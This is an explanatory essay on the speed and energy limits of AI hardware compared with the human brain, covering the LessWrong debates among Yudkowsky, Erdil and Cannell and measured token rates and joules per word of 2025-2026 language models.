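Some engineers use living neurons. Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, grew about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. They reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022) that the cells got better at Pong within minutes. The electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells and recorded their activity, which controlled the paddle. The cells received unpredictable stimulation when the paddle missed the ball and predictable stimulation when it hit. The cells played far worse than a simple program can. Many neuroscientists also objected to the word "sentience".

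In 2025 the company began selling a computer, the CL1, that holds living human neurons. The machine has to keep the cells warm, feed them, control the gases around them and remove their waste. The company says a rack of these computers uses 850 to 1,000 watts. At the brain's average of about 0.2 billionths of a watt per neuron, 800,000 neurons need less than a fifth of a milliwatt, so nearly all the electricity runs the equipment around them. The neurons work at their natural speed. They can survive for up to six months, and whatever they have learned is lost when they die, because nobody can copy their synapses into another culture.

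## 2022 to 2025: the dispute over whether faster circuits mean faster thought

BrainScaleS-2 runs its 512 model neurons a thousand times faster than living ones. Some writers on the risks of AI claim that a machine with all the abilities of a human mind could think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person, because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. Engineers and AI researchers argued about this between 2022 and 2025, mostly on the forum LessWrong. The argument soon moved from transistor speed to energy and memory, which limit a large machine much more.

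### The sum behind "10,000 times faster"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill them. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain how fast they think such an AI could run:

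1. Transistors can switch billions of times a second. At 1 billion, one switch takes a nanosecond.
2. A very fast neuron fires about 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds, which is 10 million nanoseconds.
3. Doing the work of one spike might take 1,000 switches, each waiting for the one before. That takes 1 microsecond.
4. Dividing 10 milliseconds by 1 microsecond gives 10,000.

The first two steps alone give a ratio of ten million, the figure Bostrom published in 2014. Step 3 accounts for a spike being more complicated than a switch.

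The figure of 100 spikes a second is too low. The human cells that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 338 to 453 spikes a second. These higher rates reduce the ratio of circuit speed to neuron speed, but it is still between 2,200 and 3,000.

The allowance of 1,000 switches covers a pulse whose strength changes through 999 interactions along its route, each depending on the last. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this generous because biological processes tend to happen in parallel. They don't count the work of determining whether a neuron fires, but would be surprised if that took well over 1,000 switches in a row.

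Arithmetic supports them on this point. If a neuron has 10,000 inputs and a chip has a multiplier for each one, the chip can do all the multiplications at once. Adding the results in pairs leaves 5,000 numbers, then 2,500, and a single total after 14 rounds. If each multiplication or addition takes 3 clock cycles, the one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition take 45 cycles, or 45 nanoseconds at a billion cycles a second. Seven such layers in sequence, as in the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cell, would take about a third of a microsecond.

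Distance isn't an obstacle at this speed either. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a machine the size of a large hall could exchange signals within each step.

The calculation also implicitly assumes that every neuron has its own circuits and that those circuits already hold the numbers they need. Ordinary AI chips are built quite differently. Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a machine with its rules permanently wired in, but they concede that it could not learn and that its simple on-off neurons would probably not do a brain's work.

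### The clock cycle and the useful step

The AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected that nothing useful happens in one clock cycle. His example was Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip at the time, which runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second. Reading a number from its nearest cache, a small fast memory on the chip, takes about 30 cycles. Computing one layer of a network means multiplying tables of numbers (matrices), and even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds because starting one takes time. A multiplication has to be large enough to last about 100 microseconds to keep most of the chip's circuits in use.

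The table converts Erdil's timings into cycles and compares them with the 5 milliseconds that Feldman and Ballard allowed for one neuron to act on the next.

| Operation on an A100 | Clock cycles | Time | How many fit into one neuron step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 1 | 0.7 nanoseconds | 7 million |
| Read from the nearest cache | 30 | 21 nanoseconds | 235,000 |
| Read from the second cache | 200–350 | 0.14–0.25 microseconds | 20,000–35,000 |
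| Smallest matrix multiplication | 6,300 | 4.5 microseconds | 1,100 |
| Multiplication that keeps the chip busy | 141,000 | 100 microseconds | 50 |
| One token from a large language model | 28 million | 20 milliseconds | a quarter |

The last row assumes a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, all done one after another. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce at most 50 tokens a second in sequence. The chip can work on many other requests in those 20 milliseconds, but that doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them.

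Erdil compared this with a person typing about one word a second. He estimated that the model writes about 20 times faster than the person, whereas a computer multiplies 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster. If fast circuits sped up every kind of thinking by the same factor, the two advantages would be about equal.

His figure of 20 milliseconds assumes that the operator keeps an expensive chip busy, so it is not a physical limit. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second. To reach that speed, the operator would have to split each layer among many chips and leave most of their circuits idle. The NorthPole rack that DeBole and colleagues described already takes 2.8 milliseconds per token, though with a fairly small model.

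A commenter on Erdil's post replied that the interval between a neuron's spikes isn't how long a useful thought takes either. A quick human response takes about half a second and up to 100 neuron steps. If one pass through a language model corresponds to one such response, which is only a guess, the model's 20-millisecond pass is 25 times faster.

Speed also depends on how good the answer has to be. Erdil noted that GPT-4, a larger and more capable OpenAI model, took longer per token than GPT-3.5, but argued that it still thought faster on any problem that GPT-3.5 struggled with. He added that ranking thinkers by output per second would make a pocket calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators as evidence for their side, since a calculator is far faster than a person once somebody has worked out how to make it do the right calculation. Both points are correct,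 but a calculator needs only a few numbers and a few steps, so it is weak evidence about tasks that draw on billions of stored weights.

In chess, a harder task, computers with circuits millions of times faster than neurons were for a while slower than humans at top-level play. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but according to Erdil, programs on ordinary computers of the time could match the best players only if they had far more time than their opponents.

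Erdil preferred to compare throughput. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 8 billion people do 8 × 10²⁴, and matching them would take about 8 billion H100 chips. That comparison helps estimate how much work AI could do in total, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about how long one chain of thought takes.

### A circuit for every connection

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replied to Erdil that the delays come from sharing circuits. Each connection in a brain has its own synapse, while a graphics processor uses the same multipliers for all of a network's connections in turn. The engineer calculated that an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, so giving each weight its own multiplier would take as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. The engineer estimated that such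 a machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain, which they put at one or two thousand steps a second.

This estimate is based on one clock cycle per layer. The engineer later allowed about 10 cycles per layer and found that a millionfold speedup would then need a clock of 10 billion cycles a second. The H100 runs at 1.755 billion cycles a second, so 10 cycles take 5.7 nanoseconds, about 1/175,000 of a 1-millisecond step.

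Erdil replied that such a machine would be so large that signal delays would limit its speed. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, one for each synapse on a high estimate of the brain's synapse count, it would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock could reach every part only 300,000 times a second, 300 times the engineer's lower rate for the brain. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips with their own clocks, put the chips for each layer close together and link them with optical fibre. Erdil doubted that this would help much, because waiting for signals between chips also delays each token. The delay would be smaller if most signals travelled only to the next layer, just as most connections in the brain are short.

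Cost better explains why nobody has built a machine like this. As the engineer pointed out, a company earns much more from chips that many users share, even though each user waits longer.

### Power density

Another commenter on Erdil's post compared the heat given off by chips and brains. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. A brain gives off about 10 watts from 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, which is 100,000 times less. Since engineers usually use extra power to run a faster clock, the commenter expected the brain's computation to run many thousands of times faster once somebody worked out how to put it on silicon.

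The comparison shows that matter can do more in a given space than biology has achieved, but 100,000 overstates the gain. The V100 uses about 18 times as much energy per operation as the human cortex, which reduces the ratio to about 5,600. Silicon is also only a small part of the machine. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and fills about 150 litres, mostly with fans, heat sinks and wiring. Its power density is 0.07 watts per cubic centimetre, only seven times the commenter's figure for the brain.

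A machine in a building, however, can be much larger than a brain. Even if it runs at 10,000 times the brain's speed, its parts can be hundreds of metres apart, so it can spread its heat over a large area. Its total power use then matters more than its power density, and total power use depends on how much energy each operation takes.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a minimum for one kind of operation. A bit of memory can be in one of two states. Erasing it puts it into a standard state, say 0, whichever state it was in before. Afterwards the memory has half as many possible states, so its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, has gone down. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is:

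E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this gives the 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules that Carlsmith used, or 0.0185 electronvolts, the unit in which most of this debate took place. (One electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.)

The limit applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. Adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into about 8, so a machine that then discards the original numbers has erased about 8 bits and must give off at least 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A machine that kept its inputs, so that it could run the calculation backwards, could in principle use less. Engineers call this reversible computing, and no practical computer works this way. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23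 2020* (2020), Wolpert warns that popular accounts often confuse whether a machine can recover its input from its output with whether it wastes energy. Erasure destroys the input, but a slow and careful process can do it while giving off only the minimum heat.

The human cortex spends about 0.17 picojoules on each synaptic operation, 57 million times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit. The V100 chip spends about 3 picojoules per operation, a billion times the minimum. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. He attributed this to the need to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of a neuron's fibres, and concluded that a machine could be much more efficient than a brain.

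### Cannell's case that the brain is slow because that saves energy

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in graphics programming, had a very different view. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that Landauer's figure is the wrong standard, because it applies only to a bit erased infinitely slowly or with even odds of error. His own minimum for the brain has three parts:

1. *Reliability.* Heat jostles any small switch. With a barrier of 0.02 eV a switch ends up in the wrong state almost half the time, and with 0.1 eV about 1 per cent of the time. It takes about 1 eV, 50 times Landauer's figure, to make errors very rare.
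2. *Precision.* A synapse signals a quantity by letting ions through. If about N ions pass, their number varies by chance by about √N. To tell 256 levels apart, which is 8 bits, this variation has to be no more than 1/256 of the total, so N must be about 65,000. Cannell used 100,000 ions at 0.1 eV each, or 0.0016 picojoules per operation. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt, or slightly more.
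3. *Wiring.* Cannell estimated that a wire uses about 1 eV for each bit it carries one nanometre. That comes to about a tenth of a picojoule per millimetre, close to what real chips use. The brain has roughly a billion metres of fibre. If it carries 10 bits a second, sending those signals takes about another watt.

The total is 1 or 2 watts, and Cannell put the brain's actual use at about 10 watts. He concluded that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best a computer of its size could do.

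The precision step depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at about 5 bits, which would need only about 1,000 ions, but he argues that the few very precise synapses use most of the energy.

Cannell then used the result to argue that power use limits the brain's speed. Each operation uses about the same energy however often it happens, so power rises in proportion to speed. By his figures, an electronic brain as efficient as the real one would use 10 watts at the brain's rate of about 1,000 steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. A brain-sized version of the fastest one would have a surface hotter than the sun's. He ruled out the brain's low voltage as the reason for its speed, since transistors at similar voltages could still switch about a million times a second.

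With a fixed 10 watts of power, a designer can either read a huge memory slowly or a small one quickly. Cannell argued that a learning machine should choose the huge memory, because it has to store what it has learned. He therefore expected that even a superintelligence running on conventional hardware would be little faster than an electronic brain built from similar chips with the same clock speed.

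The heat problem is less serious than the comparison with the sun suggests. Computer makers already cool chips that give off 100 watts per square centimetre, and at that density a 10-megawatt machine would need 10 square metres of silicon. Signals could not cross a machine of that size in a billionth of a second, so signal delay would be a problem for a millionfold speed-up. By Cannell's reasoning, a machine running at 10,000 times the brain's speed would use 100 kilowatts and need only a tenth of a square metre of silicon.

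### The argument over the limit

Cannell used his analysis to argue against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023), claiming that a synapse does the work of an analogue multiplier, which needs far more energy than a simple switch. Yudkowsky was unconvinced. In comments that spxtr, a pseudonymous contributor, later collected, he pointed out that each spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules at a synapse and moves thousands of ions, and that each step wastes energy. He asked why so much redundancy was necessary. Cannell answers with the precision argument, which holds that thousands of particles are needed to keep noise from overwhelming the signal.

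DaemonicSigil, another pseudonymous contributor, rejected this in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), pointing out that nothing in physics requires a machine to represent a number by counting particles. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits and so needs no more than 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV on Cannell's account. Moving a bit has no minimum energy either. For example, a full hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

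DaemonicSigil also disputed the factor of 50 for reliability, arguing that a reliable bit does need a high barrier, but a well-designed machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit. Cannell replied that only reversible computers could do that, and that he had meant conventional machines, which turn the energy into heat. On wires, Cannell had already argued that optical links are too bulky for the short distances inside a chip and that superconductors are impractical. DaemonicSigil answered that these are engineering difficulties that future inventors might overcome. Cannell then agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

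Physicists who spoke to Open Philanthropy in 2020 had also doubted that the brain is close to Landauer's limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely and mentions cells that use gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. According to notes Open Philanthropy published of another conversation, Professor Kaplan expected that the operations in neurons are not even close to thermodynamically reversible. Neither statement contradicts Cannell's weaker claim about conventional computers.

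A contest on that weaker claim drew more than 100 technical comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (July 2023) reports that the winners included DaemonicSigil, Erdil and spxtr. At Erdil's suggestion, spxtr calculated the losses in an ordinary coaxial cable and found that it would use less energy per bit than Cannell's rule for wires allows. The organiser, a self-described layman who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical of them and thought the rule was probably invalid. He still considered Cannell's points about the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy sensible and important.

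Coaxial cable weakens the claim that the brain's wiring is near a physical limit, but it is too thick to fit between transistors. The wires in chips take about as much energy as Cannell said, whether or not a physical limit is the reason.

### Buying more power

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), the post that launched the contest, describes his position as a claim about practical 10-watt computers. A data centre can use much more power than that. A comment on the post illustrated this with a hypothetical machine that performs as well as a human brain but uses 1,000 times the power. It would draw 20 kilowatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost 2 dollars an hour, much less than most skilled workers earn.

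Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, similarly replied to Cannell that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell accepted that energy would not hold back the first machines as capable as people, but thought it would limit far more capable ones. He calculated that a typical 1-gigawatt power plant could run about a million graphics processors, and that a data centre of that size would cost over $100 billion. In 2023, Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 of its best chips a year. Companies have since built data centres that draw nearly a gigawatt.

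If Cannell is right about the energy each operation needs, a brain-sized machine that was as efficient as a brain and 10,000 times faster would use 200 kilowatts, assuming the brain uses 20 watts. It might use less if he is wrong, but a data centre could supply the power in either case. Energy use alone therefore doesn't rule out the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares claim, although no existing hardware is as efficient as the brain at that scale.

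Yudkowsky gave another reason why machines should need less computing than brains. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (April 2023) quotes him as reasoning that a machine able to do a billion sequential operations per second can do some jobs with far fewer operations than one limited to 100 per second. For example, a serial machine can search an alphabetical list of a million names in 20 comparisons by repeatedly halving the list, while a parallel machine that checks every name at once makes a million comparisons.

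Cannell answered that a purely serial processor does one thing per clock cycle and wastes nearly all of its transistors, of which a large chip has almost 100 billion. He noted that the most capable AI systems are highly parallel networks with few steps in sequence. Yudkowsky showed that serial shortcuts exist for some problems, but nobody has found one that replaces most of the work in a large network.

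### How fast a machine can read its own memory

Memory is the tightest constraint on ordinary chips. Suppose a network has 100 trillion (10¹⁴) weights, about the low estimate of the number of synapses in a brain, and each weight takes one byte. A chip like the H100 has about 80 gigabytes of main memory, so it takes 1,250 chips to hold the network. Each chip can read about 3.3 terabytes a second, so it can read its whole memory about 41 times a second, or once every 24 milliseconds.

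In general, if N chips each read B bytes a second and the machine has to read W bytes for each step, then:

steps per second = N · B / W

When all the chips are full, N is W divided by the capacity of one chip, so W cancels out. The speed then depends only on how quickly a chip can read its own memory, not on the clock rate or the size of the network.

A brain in which each neuron takes 5 milliseconds to act on the next can make 200 steps a second. If the machine has to use every weight in each step, it makes 41 steps a second, about a fifth as many as the brain, even though its clock ticks more than a billion times a second. But if the network is arranged in layers and one pass through all of them is enough for an answer, the machine finishes in 24 milliseconds, about 20 times faster than a person's half-second response.

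Using 12,500 chips, each a tenth full, would raise the machine's speed to 410 steps a second. Smaller networks also run faster. The original 1,250 chips could read a network of 1 trillion weights about 4,100 times a second, although Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication would limit a 100-layer model to about 1,100 steps a second.

Operators prefer to fill the time a chip spends waiting on memory with other work. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a graphics processor can do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second but only about 10¹² memory operations, so it can use each weight about 1,000 times per read. Cannell therefore expected the 1,000 or so chips needed to hold a brain-sized network to run 1,000 copies of it at about the brain's speed. Sharing each read among many users, called batching, raises throughput but doesn't speed up any single copy.

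Moving the weights also takes a lot of energy. Cannell calculated that reading a brain-sized network once from memory chips 3 centimetres away takes almost 3 kilojoules. At 100 reads a second, that is almost 300 kilowatts, about 15,000 times the brain's total power. A brain leaves its weights in place and sends only its neurons' outputs over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times less data.

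The result is very different when all the memory is on the chip. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with about 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory that it can read at about 21,000 terabytes a second. Holding the network would take about 2,270 wafers. Each could read its whole memory 480,000 times a second, 2,400 times the brain's 200 steps a second. At about 23 kilowatts per wafer, the machine would use about 52 megawatts.

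The calculation above also assumes that every weight matters at every step, which isn't true of a brain. Cannell estimated that a synapse acts about once every two seconds on average. A network that used its weights as rarely would need only 5 × 10¹³ weight uses for each second of brain activity, 400 times fewer than one that used all its weights 200 times a second.

| Machine | Chips | Speed relative to the brain, all weights used in every step | Speed relative to the brain, mostly silent network |
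|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on separate chips (80 GB, 3.3 TB/s) | 1,250 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Memory on the silicon (44 GB, 21,000 TB/s) | 2,270 | 2,400 | 950,000 |

The figures in the last column are upper limits. Ordinary memory delivers data in blocks, but the weights that a network with few active neurons needs are scattered across it. If each read fetches 64 bytes and the chip uses only one of them, the first machine's advantage falls from 80 to about 1.3. Storing each neuron's weights together would recover some of the loss.

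On the wafers, other limits apply long before a speedup of 950,000 times. At that speed, a neuron's 5 milliseconds shrink to 5 nanoseconds. Light travels 1.6 metres in that time, but adding up 10,000 inputs takes about 45 nanoseconds. Wafers also have to exchange their neurons' results. If the network has 100 billion neurons and all of them are active at each step, each wafer has to send results for 44 million neurons. At 480,000 steps a second and one byte per neuron, that is 21 terabytes a second, more than six times the rate at which an H100 can read its own memory. Wafers with slower links would spend most of their time waiting for data. If most neurons were inactive at each step, the wafers would need to send far fewer messages.

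### How much faster a machine could think

Dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate does not give the difference in thinking speed, as the popular form of the argument assumes. A busy A100 takes about 141,000 clock cycles to run one layer, and on a brain-sized network, memory alone can make ordinary chips run slower than the brain. Where such chips do think faster than people, they are tens of times faster in these examples, partly because they run networks much smaller than a brain.

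Yudkowsky and Soares make a more careful claim, about what current transistors could do in a suitable machine, and it holds up. A chain of a few hundred clock cycles per neuron step is plausible, the power is available, and a 10,000-fold speedup leaves enough time for signals to cross a building. But reaching that speed requires a machine that keeps its weights beside its arithmetic and has enough circuits to use them all at once, and someone must know which network to run. Brains already meet the first requirement, so the argument for speed also supports copying the brain's arrangement of memory, though it gives no reason to copy spikes or membranes.

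Faster thinking would not speed up everything to the same degree. One commenter on Erdil's post imagined an AI that does a decade of engine design in a day, about 3,650 times faster than people. Workers then need a month to build the prototypes and another to test them. If a good engine takes ten rounds of design, building and testing, the project takes 20 months instead of 100 years, which is 60 times faster.

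## 2025 to 2026: the measured speed and energy use of language models

Yudkowsky, Erdil and Cannell argued mostly about machines that nobody had built. Language models allow a more direct comparison with people, because both write text for many of the same purposes. Researchers can measure how many words each writes per second and how much energy each word takes.

### Human speech and the 10-bit limit

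People speak at a median of about 200 words a minute in conversation, or 3.3 a second. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what neuromorphic engineering can offer language models, gives a range of 100 to 300 words a minute for most speech.

People might think faster than they speak. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tested this by converting many kinds of behaviour into bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

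To see whether this limit comes from slow finger movements, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube first, which took one record holder about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second, with almost no movement. The other activities they list range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. A person's senses take in about a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister consider the gap between this and the slower rates unexplained.

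The 10-bit figure is a poor measure of how much work goes into each choice. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 moves has produced 5 bits, however much work her brain did.

### Tokens per second for one user

Memory bandwidth limits ordinary AI chips, and Cerebras avoids this limit by keeping all of a model's weights on its wafers. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs about 23 wafers.

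In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, which is therefore about 54 tokens a second. Only a small group of customers had access, and the figures come from the companies themselves.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, timed Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras (Miller 2026, *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark*). That was 6.7 times as fast as the best provider using graphics processors and 23 times as fast as the average one. A year earlier, according to Business Wire, the firm had timed the smaller Llama 4 Maverick at 2,522 tokens a second on Cerebras and 1,038 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Software also affects speed. The vLLM project, which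 develops free software for running models, helped the cloud company DigitalOcean reach 230 tokens a second on DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most providers achieved.

The table converts these rates into multiples of human speed. It assumes four tokens for every three English words, a common rule of thumb. For the model's text, it uses 5 letters per word and 1 bit per letter, as Zheng and Meister did for the typist's.

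| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech at 200 words a minute | Multiple of 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 12 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6, best graphics-processor service | about 146 | 33 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, DigitalOcean | 230 | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | up to 750 | 170 | 280 |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 220 | 370 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Nvidia Blackwell | 1,038 | 230 | 390 |
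| Llama 4 Maverick, Cerebras | 2,522 | 570 | 950 |

*Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a team leader at the robot maker 1X, equates 10 bits a second with one token a second, which would make the Cerebras version of GPT-5.6 Sol 750 times faster than a person. That conversion treats all tokens in a 1,024-token vocabulary as equally likely. Zheng and Meister warn against making the same mistake with keyboard keys, because the next letter is usually largely predictable.

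The models in these examples write about 10 to 600 times as fast as people talk. The 10,000-fold speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares defended would require about 44,000 tokens a second, 18 times the fastest rate in the table.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that models are still far from any physical limit. It cites a test in which Cerebras ran a 70-billion-weight model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. The essay's guess is that the task could take 10 milliseconds, 150 times less, if engineers used a vocabulary with much longer tokens, compressed the model's reasoning, wired the weights permanently into the chip and cooled it heavily to run it at a higher clock rate. That would be more than 10,000 times faster than speech. But the guess assumes that a much smaller and simpler model would write equally good programs, and nobody has shown that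 all these improvements can be combined.

One recent gain comes from using different machines to read prompts and write replies. According to Patel and Singh, a model reads a prompt all at once, which keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits busy. But it writes one token at a time and uses each fetched weight only once, so the circuits are mostly idle while data arrives from memory. Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* describes a joint system in which Nvidia's graphics processors read the prompts and Cerebras's wafers write the replies.

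### From tokens to finished work

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning, which the user may never see, before they answer. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-word answer of 400 tokens. At 54 tokens a second this takes 100 seconds, slightly longer than a person needs to say 300 words. At 750 tokens a second it takes 7 seconds. The person may also have to think before speaking, so the fair comparison is the time each needs to finish the whole task.

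*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports two timings from tests that Cerebras ran itself. On GDP-Val, a set of tasks drawn from professional work, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. If it wrote 14 times as fast and nothing else changed, writing must have taken about 88 per cent of the original time. A model that wrote instantly would still need the other 12 per cent, so it would finish only about 9 times as fast as the standard version.

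The second test used Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, about 7 times as long. Cerebras gives an 11-fold difference in writing speed. Er describes the accuracy as comparable. The difference in time also depends on how many tokens each model writes per question, so it doesn't measure hardware speed alone.

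Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for tools, such as programs that the model starts. OpenAI's researchers often launch experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning. The company says the faster model is starting to let them repeat this cycle several times in a working day. Experiments still take time to run, however quickly a model writes.

*Ultra Instinct* put the delay before a large model's first token at about 500 milliseconds in 2025, and at 500 to 1,000 milliseconds for voice models. It estimated that people in conversation react to one another 5 to 10 times a second. A model that writes far faster than anyone can talk may therefore still be slower than a person to respond, which matters for a robot that has to catch something or notice that someone wants to interrupt.

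Tokens per second also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or concise. A fast model can sometimes make up for lower quality by writing ten answers and keeping the best, but only if the model or someone else can identify the best one.

### Six joules a word

Olin-Ammentorp compared energy use in the same units. A brain uses 20 watts, and a person speaks 3.33 words a second, so each word takes:

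20 / 3.33 = 6 joules

Someone who speaks at 100 words a minute uses 12 joules a word, and someone who speaks at 300 words a minute uses 4. The machine figures come from published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, converted from joules per token by counting two tokens a word. The models used clearly less energy per word than a human speaker.

His statistical test adds little support for this because he generated the human figures by assuming that speaking rates follow a bell curve between 100 and 300 words a minute. The test cannot detect a mistake in the choice of 20 watts or of speech as the task.

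Assuming two tokens per word is cautious, because ordinary English takes fewer. Under that assumption, a model must use less than 3 joules per token to use less energy per word than the brain. At four tokens for every three words, the limit rises to 4.5 joules, which widens the models' lead. Long or rare words take more tokens, as does text in many other languages.

Measuring only the chips understates a model's energy use. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which uses a newer version of the same benchmark, attributes 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's energy use to AI chips. Including the rest multiplies a model's figure by 1.4 to 2.

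*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that a model with 120 billion weights uses 0.37 joules for each token it writes. That is 0.5 joules a word at four tokens for every three words, or 0.75 at two tokens a word. Including the rest of the data centre raises the range to between 0.7 and 1.5 joules a word, an eighth to a quarter of the brain's figure. The estimate assumes that energy rises in proportion to the number of weights and that arithmetic uses most of it, which is roughly true only on a busy chip. It also puts the energy for reading a token above that for writing one, whereas Abreu and colleagues found that reading used far less energy than writing on an H100.

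Hidden reasoning can cancel this lead. If a model writes seven tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, each visible word takes eight times as much energy, or 6 to 12 joules.

### Charging the whole brain to speech

A speaking person's brain is also seeing, keeping the body upright and running its own upkeep. Olin-Ammentorp charges all of this to speech because none of it is optional. Other choices give very different results:

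| What to charge to each word | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Only the extra power of hard thinking, under 1 watt | under 0.3 |
| The cortex, about 9 watts | 2.7 |
| The whole brain, 20 watts | 6 |
| The whole body, about 100 watts | 30 |
| The whole brain, for someone who takes an hour to write 500 words | 144 |

Matching the first row requires subtracting a chip's idle power from the model's figure. A busy chip uses most of its power on its task, so this would lower the 0.5 joules a word only a little, and the brain would use slightly less energy per word. This comparison is suitable when the person would be awake and the data centre running anyway.

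Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules is the better match for a model's total electricity use, since a brain cannot speak without the rest of its activity. For many jobs, the last row is a better comparison than speech, because people take much longer to write something carefully than to say it. In both rows, a busy model uses less energy per word than a person, but neither row measures whether the words are equally good.

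### Why one user alone costs so much

A model's low energy use depends on batching, because users served together share each reading of the weights. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as:

E(b) = (m · b + k) / b = m + k / b

Here b is the number of users in the batch, k is the energy per step that they share, and m is the energy each user adds. As b grows, each user's share of k shrinks towards zero and the energy per token approaches m.

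Patel and Singh put fetching 8 bytes from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, so reading 70 billion one-byte weights takes 11 to 23 joules. Newer memory uses less, but a chip also draws power while it waits. At 3 picojoules each, 70 billion arithmetic operations take only 0.2 joules. Taking k = 10 joules and m = 0.2 joules as round numbers gives:

| Users in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
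|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

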